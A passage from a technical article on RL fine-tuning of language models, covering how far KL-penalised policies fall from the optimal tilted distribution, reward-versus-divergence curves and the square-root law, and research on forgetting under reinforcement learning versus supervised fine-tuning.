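| One-star reviews | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Leading into a continuation | 19.37 | 14.07 | 13.27 | 4.90 |

A divergence of 1 is not negligible. A policy would have that divergence if it produced only a set of responses with 37% of the target's probability, in the same proportions as π\*. For a divergence of 19.37, that set would have only about four billionths of the target's probability.

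PPO is trained to minimize the measure in the first column, yet on the third task the distributional policy gradient did better on that measure too. PPO's shortfall there therefore probably came from a failure of training, not only from a limit on what the network could represent. However, the distributional policy gradient had an advantage because it trained on exact samples from the target, while PPO trained only on its own samples.

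No one appears to have published an estimate of this gap for a large language model. An exact sample from π\* is hard to get when π₀ rarely earns a high reward, and without one, only the lower bound on log Z is available. An underestimate of log Z makes the trained policy look closer to π\* than it is.

Reweighted samples can be used to compare the share of responses with some property under the trained policy and under π\*, without computing log Z. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes another way to approximate samples from π\*, Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a changed response and accepts or rejects it so that the distribution of responses approaches π\*. The paper uses these samples to choose better answers at test time, but they could also be used to measure how close a trained policy is to π\*.

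### A case small enough to compute

When there are few enough possible responses, a trained model's distance to the target can be computed exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* uses three tokens and sequences of length three, so there are 27 possible responses. A response earns 1 if its first and last tokens match and 0 otherwise. The trained policy chooses each token by looking only at the one before it, so it can't represent the required match in general, but it can always earn the reward by repeating one token.

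The optimizer followed exact gradients of J from π₀. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them. As β goes to zero, π\* approaches π₀ conditioned on success (the filtered model), which gives about 49% of its probability to the six valid sequences that had almost none under the trained policy.

Turning the most concentrated policies into the filtered model would require moving 67% of their probability, compared with only 37% for the closest policy found in the same restricted family. But a closer match here comes with a lower success rate. Another comparison policy, fitted to the filtered model by minimizing the forward KL, succeeded only 39% of the time, barely more than π₀ at 35%.

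The same collapse occurred for small β when the policy conditioned on both earlier tokens and so could represent the target exactly. In that case, the gradient of J is zero only at π\*, so the collapsed policy must still have been changing, however slowly.

### Reward against divergence

For large models, researchers more often plot the average reward against the KL divergence from π₀. Such a plot can reveal a gap without any estimate of Z. Let π_t be the tilted policy with the same average reward as a trained policy π. The log ratio log(π_t/π₀) is r/β minus a constant, so it has the same average under π as under π_t, and

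$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

A policy's distance from the tilted policy equals its divergence minus the minimum divergence needed for its average reward. In the A, B, C example, the ordinary gradient's policy with an average reward of 1.00 had a divergence of 2.22. The minimum for that reward is 1.27, so the policy's distance from the tilted policy is 0.95.

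*Direct Preference Optimization* reports an experiment in which 22 models were trained to write text with a given sentiment, under restraints of varying strength. Reward and divergence from the reference model were measured every 100 steps. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward function, so PPO's policies were short of the optimum. At equal reward, PPO's extra divergence over DPO is a lower bound on its distance from the optimum, because DPO may also have fallen short.

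*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* compares PPO with a method that learns action values, on summarization and dialogue. The two methods reached very similar combinations of reward and divergence over a range of penalty weights. Both may have reached the target or fallen short of it by similar amounts.

Policies with the same reward and divergence can be very different. In the A, B, C example, consider these two:

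| Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | KL from π₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.66 |
| 0.124, 0.752, 0.124 | 1.00 | 1.66 |

The two policies occupy the same point on the plot of reward against divergence, even though one never answers B and the other answers B three times out of four. A point determines the distribution only if it lies on the exact frontier, where the divergence is the smallest possible for the reward. Locating that frontier for a large model again requires the normalizing constant Z.

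### The square-root law

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward in their RLHF runs rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. This pattern is consistent with the closed form when rewards are Gaussian, but also with many other policies.

Suppose that training has changed the log-probability of each response by a small amount, ε·d(y), apart from the constant that keeps the probabilities summing to one. To leading order, the reward has risen by ε times the covariance of r and d under π₀, and the divergence is ε² times half the variance of d. Eliminating ε gives

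$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mu\approx\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)},$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under π₀, and ρ is the correlation between r and d. Any smooth path that raises the reward from the start therefore begins with a square-root law. Only the slope distinguishes the tilt, for which ρ = 1.

Even the slope is a weak test. In the A, B, C example, the ordinary gradient starts with ρ = 0.92, so its curve is at first only 8% below the ideal one, but its path later moves far from every tilted policy. A useful test would measure σ from samples of π₀, compare the slope with σ√2, and continue well beyond the region where the approximation holds.

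At larger divergences, the shape of the reward curve depends on the distribution of rewards. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward in their PPO runs as the square root of the divergence times a factor that falls slowly as the divergence grows. The falling factor accounts for over-optimization. Aouad and colleagues later fitted a curve to reweighted pools, which measures the tilt itself and provides little evidence about trained networks.

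For pass-or-fail rewards, the closed form predicts a different curve. If π₀ succeeds with probability p₀, the smallest divergence at which a policy can succeed with probability p is

$$p\log\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}.$$

Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.76 nats. At that divergence, the square-root law with σ = 0.3 predicts a success rate of only 66%. A model trained on checkable problems should therefore depart from the law if it stays close to the tilted path.

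### RL's Razor

Research on forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new task, provides evidence that reinforcement learning does stay fairly close. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO on the language model and REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, on the robot model. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

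The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that performed equally well on the new task. They tested the language models' old skills in general knowledge, programming and following instructions, and the robot's in opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning left these skills nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most of all when the model learned mathematics by copying DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

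To look for a cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small problem called ParityMNIST. A network is given an image of a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so an image of a 4 has five correct labels. They first trained a three-layer network on this task and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, then trained it further on parity alone and measured how much it forgot of FashionMNIST. They describe the problem as simple enough for full convergence, though each run lasted only one or two passes through the data.

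In this problem, the KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the *new* task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, meaning that a fitted curve explained 96% of the variation. Results from reinforcement learning and supervised training fell on the same curve. In the language models, R² was 0.71. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting less well, with an R² of at most 0.58 in the small problem.

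The divergence in this result is KL(π₀‖π), the reverse of the direction in J. For a pass-or-fail reward the two are closely related. A derivation in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) implies that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=D(p_0,p)+p_0\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0^{+}\,\|\,\pi^{+})+(1-p_0)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0^{-}\,\|\,\pi^{-}).$$

Here D(p₀, p) depends only on the two success rates, and the superscripts mark each policy's distribution among successful and among failed responses. For a given success rate, the divergence is smallest when π keeps π₀'s proportions within each group. Every tilted policy does this, so it is the nearest policy to π₀ at its success rate, in both directions of the divergence. As the success rate approaches 100%, the nearest policy approaches the filtered model.

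As success becomes certain, however, KL(π‖π₀) for the nearest policy approaches log(1/p₀), while KL(π₀‖π) grows without limit. In the small problem, KL(π‖π₀), the direction used in J, predicted forgetting almost as well as KL(π₀‖π), with an R² of 0.93.

### How near is the nearest successful policy?

Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that, among the policies that solve a task, reinforcement learning tends to find those closest to π₀. The closest of these is the β → 0 limit of π\*, but their experiment suggests that training without a KL penalty didn't reach it.

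On ParityMNIST, the nearest perfectly accurate distribution can be calculated for each image, and supervised labels can be drawn from it. For comparison, ordinary supervised training labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, or used two labels for each parity. Training on labels drawn from the calculated distributions preserved more knowledge about clothes than reinforcement learning did at the same accuracy.

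This result seems to depend more on the distribution a network learned than on the algorithm that trained it. When the researchers trained a second network on the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning, it matched the first on both tasks within noise. The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning had moved the network towards the filtered model but stopped some distance away.

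Kruszewski and colleagues train models to approximate the filtered model, using a family of divergences that ranges from one direction of KL to the other. On theorems in the proof language Lean, the choice of divergence changed the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@256, and the best pass@256 came from the end of the range that penalizes models for missing correct proofs. All these methods aim at the same distribution, so most of the resulting models must also have missed it.

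*RL's Razor* also includes a theorem that policy gradient converges to the successful policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀). The proof replaces gradient steps with repeated rounds of filtering and fitting. Each round keeps only the current policy's successful responses, then fits the policy to them by maximum likelihood, either exactly or with errors that have a finite sum over all rounds. If the policy is a complete table of response probabilities, one round gives the filtered model.

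Ordinary policy gradient takes only one small step towards each fit before the distribution changes again, and can reach a different result. In the earlier calculation with two correct answers, exact gradients on a complete table raised the ratio between them from 2 to 28, while the nearest successful policy would have kept it at 2.

The theorem also assumes that the policies form an exponential family in which every response has positive probability, and that this family contains a perfectly successful policy. These conditions conflict whenever a wrong response exists, so the result can hold at best as a limit, and even that can fail. For example, if the two-weight city network starts from coin flips and gets a reward of 1 for both New York and Los Angeles, filtering leaves each city with 50%. The best fit to that is coin flips again, so the success rate stays at 50% forever, though sampling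 noise would break the tie in practice. Shenfeld and colleagues note that neural networks generally don't satisfy the assumption about the family, and they offer the theorem as an explanation of a tendency.

### Why on-policy data matter

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses and lowers the probability of bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry questions and found that training on the model's own responses was what reduced forgetting. A version of REINFORCE that learned only from correct responses caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO, an offline method that also learned from incorrect responses, behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

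In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Training Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, raised its accuracy by 60.4 percentage points and slightly improved its average on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a larger model raised accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 36.4 points.

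Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to this trade-off, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. So in most cases the KL term in J, which is meant to keep the policy near π₀, was not what preserved old skills.

The most informative comparison is with Self-SFT, which samples five responses per prompt from the starting model, keeps the correct ones, and trains on them for two epochs. Those responses are exact samples from the filtered model, the same kind of target that worked best on ParityMNIST, yet Self-SFT caused severe forgetting. The table gives the average drop on other tasks in percentage points, followed by the estimated KL(π₀‖π) on the new task.

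| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT on another model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 34.6, KL 39.3 | 28.9, KL 48.4 | 0.3, KL 4.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0, KL 3.0 | 11.9, KL 9.2 | 0.5, KL 0.4 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3, KL 796.7 | 24.2, KL 1,254.7 | −0.6, KL 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5, KL 896.1 | 29.5, KL 846.6 | 0.9, KL 34.9 |

The two results are compatible if Self-SFT never came close to its target. A policy that fails 1% of the time on every prompt, but keeps π₀'s proportions among correct responses and among incorrect ones, has a KL(π₀‖π) of at most 4.6, far below most of the Self-SFT figures. A digit has only five correct labels, so a network can learn the whole distribution from a modest number of examples. But five long texts provide almost no information about the distribution of all correct texts, and a network that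 trains on them repeatedly may learn those particular texts.

When Chen and colleagues sampled new responses at the start of each epoch, supervised training matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning with little or no forgetting. Refreshing the data helps because each round's target is close to the current policy, so a small sample represents it better.

The table also allows a rough test of GRPO against π\*. These runs used rewards of 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.05. For such rewards,

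$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi^*)=\log\left(1-p_0+p_0e^{1/\beta}\right)-\frac{p_0}{\beta}.$$

At β = 0.05, the KL divergence of π\* from the reference model can't exceed about 16, whatever p₀ is. The estimates for the trained policies on Countdown are 34.9 and 70.6, so if these are roughly right, neither policy can be close to π\* on those prompts. The estimates come from 100 evaluation examples, and the excess could reflect GRPO's different fixed point, incomplete training or imperfect generalization to new puzzles. The smaller estimates for general knowledge don't show that the policies are close to π\*, because a policy that has barely moved from the reference model also has a small divergence.

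### Does the forgetting law hold elsewhere?

The same table counts against the claim that divergence on the new task determines forgetting. GRPO on Countdown had a divergence of 70.6 and forgot nothing, whereas Self-SFT on general knowledge had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points. Across all their models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting on every task, however, so the law separates the methods better than it predicts how much a given model will forget.

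*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports mixed results for methods that add new facts to a model. Larger divergences went with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation rests on only six models, so the results don't refute the law, but they do give reason to doubt that it is universal.

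Theoretical results can make reinforcement learning look safe by assuming a target that retains old skills. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models a policy as a mixture of an old skill and a new one. Supervised training on new data alone drives the old skill's share to zero, while reinforcement learning preserves it, but only the reinforcement learning target explicitly includes the old skill. If a fraction of the supervised data comes from the old task, the old skill keeps that same share of the optimal policy. Chen and colleagues simulate a similar mixture and find that reinforcement learning also starts to forget when the new skill is far from anything the policy already does.

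Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets!*, dispute the general claim. They argue that earlier tests used old datasets, which the models may have seen in pretraining, or tasks that were too similar. They used standard reinforcement learning to train vision-language models on five recent tasks in succession, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The models forgot earlier tasks badly. GRPO's KL penalty didn't prevent this and made new tasks harder to learn.

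Their explanation is that GRPO measures the penalty on prompts from the current task, whereas forgetting happens on other prompts. They prove that if rewards on an old task have a range of B, the average reward there can change by at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)},$$

where π_old is the policy before the new training and the divergence is an average over *old* prompts. With a range of 1, a divergence of 0.02 limits the loss to ten percentage points. Divergence on the new task is a good substitute only if the two sets of prompts are similar, which may be why the law held so well in some experiments and poorly in others.

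The closed form defines π\* separately for each prompt, but prompts share the network's weights, so a network can match π\* on every prompt it trains on and still forget earlier tasks. If the objective also included the old prompts, with the same reward for every response to a given old prompt and the policy from before the new training as the reference, the target on those prompts would be the old policy. This requires data from the earlier tasks. Luo and colleagues instead penalize changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, and report less forgetting at three model sizes.
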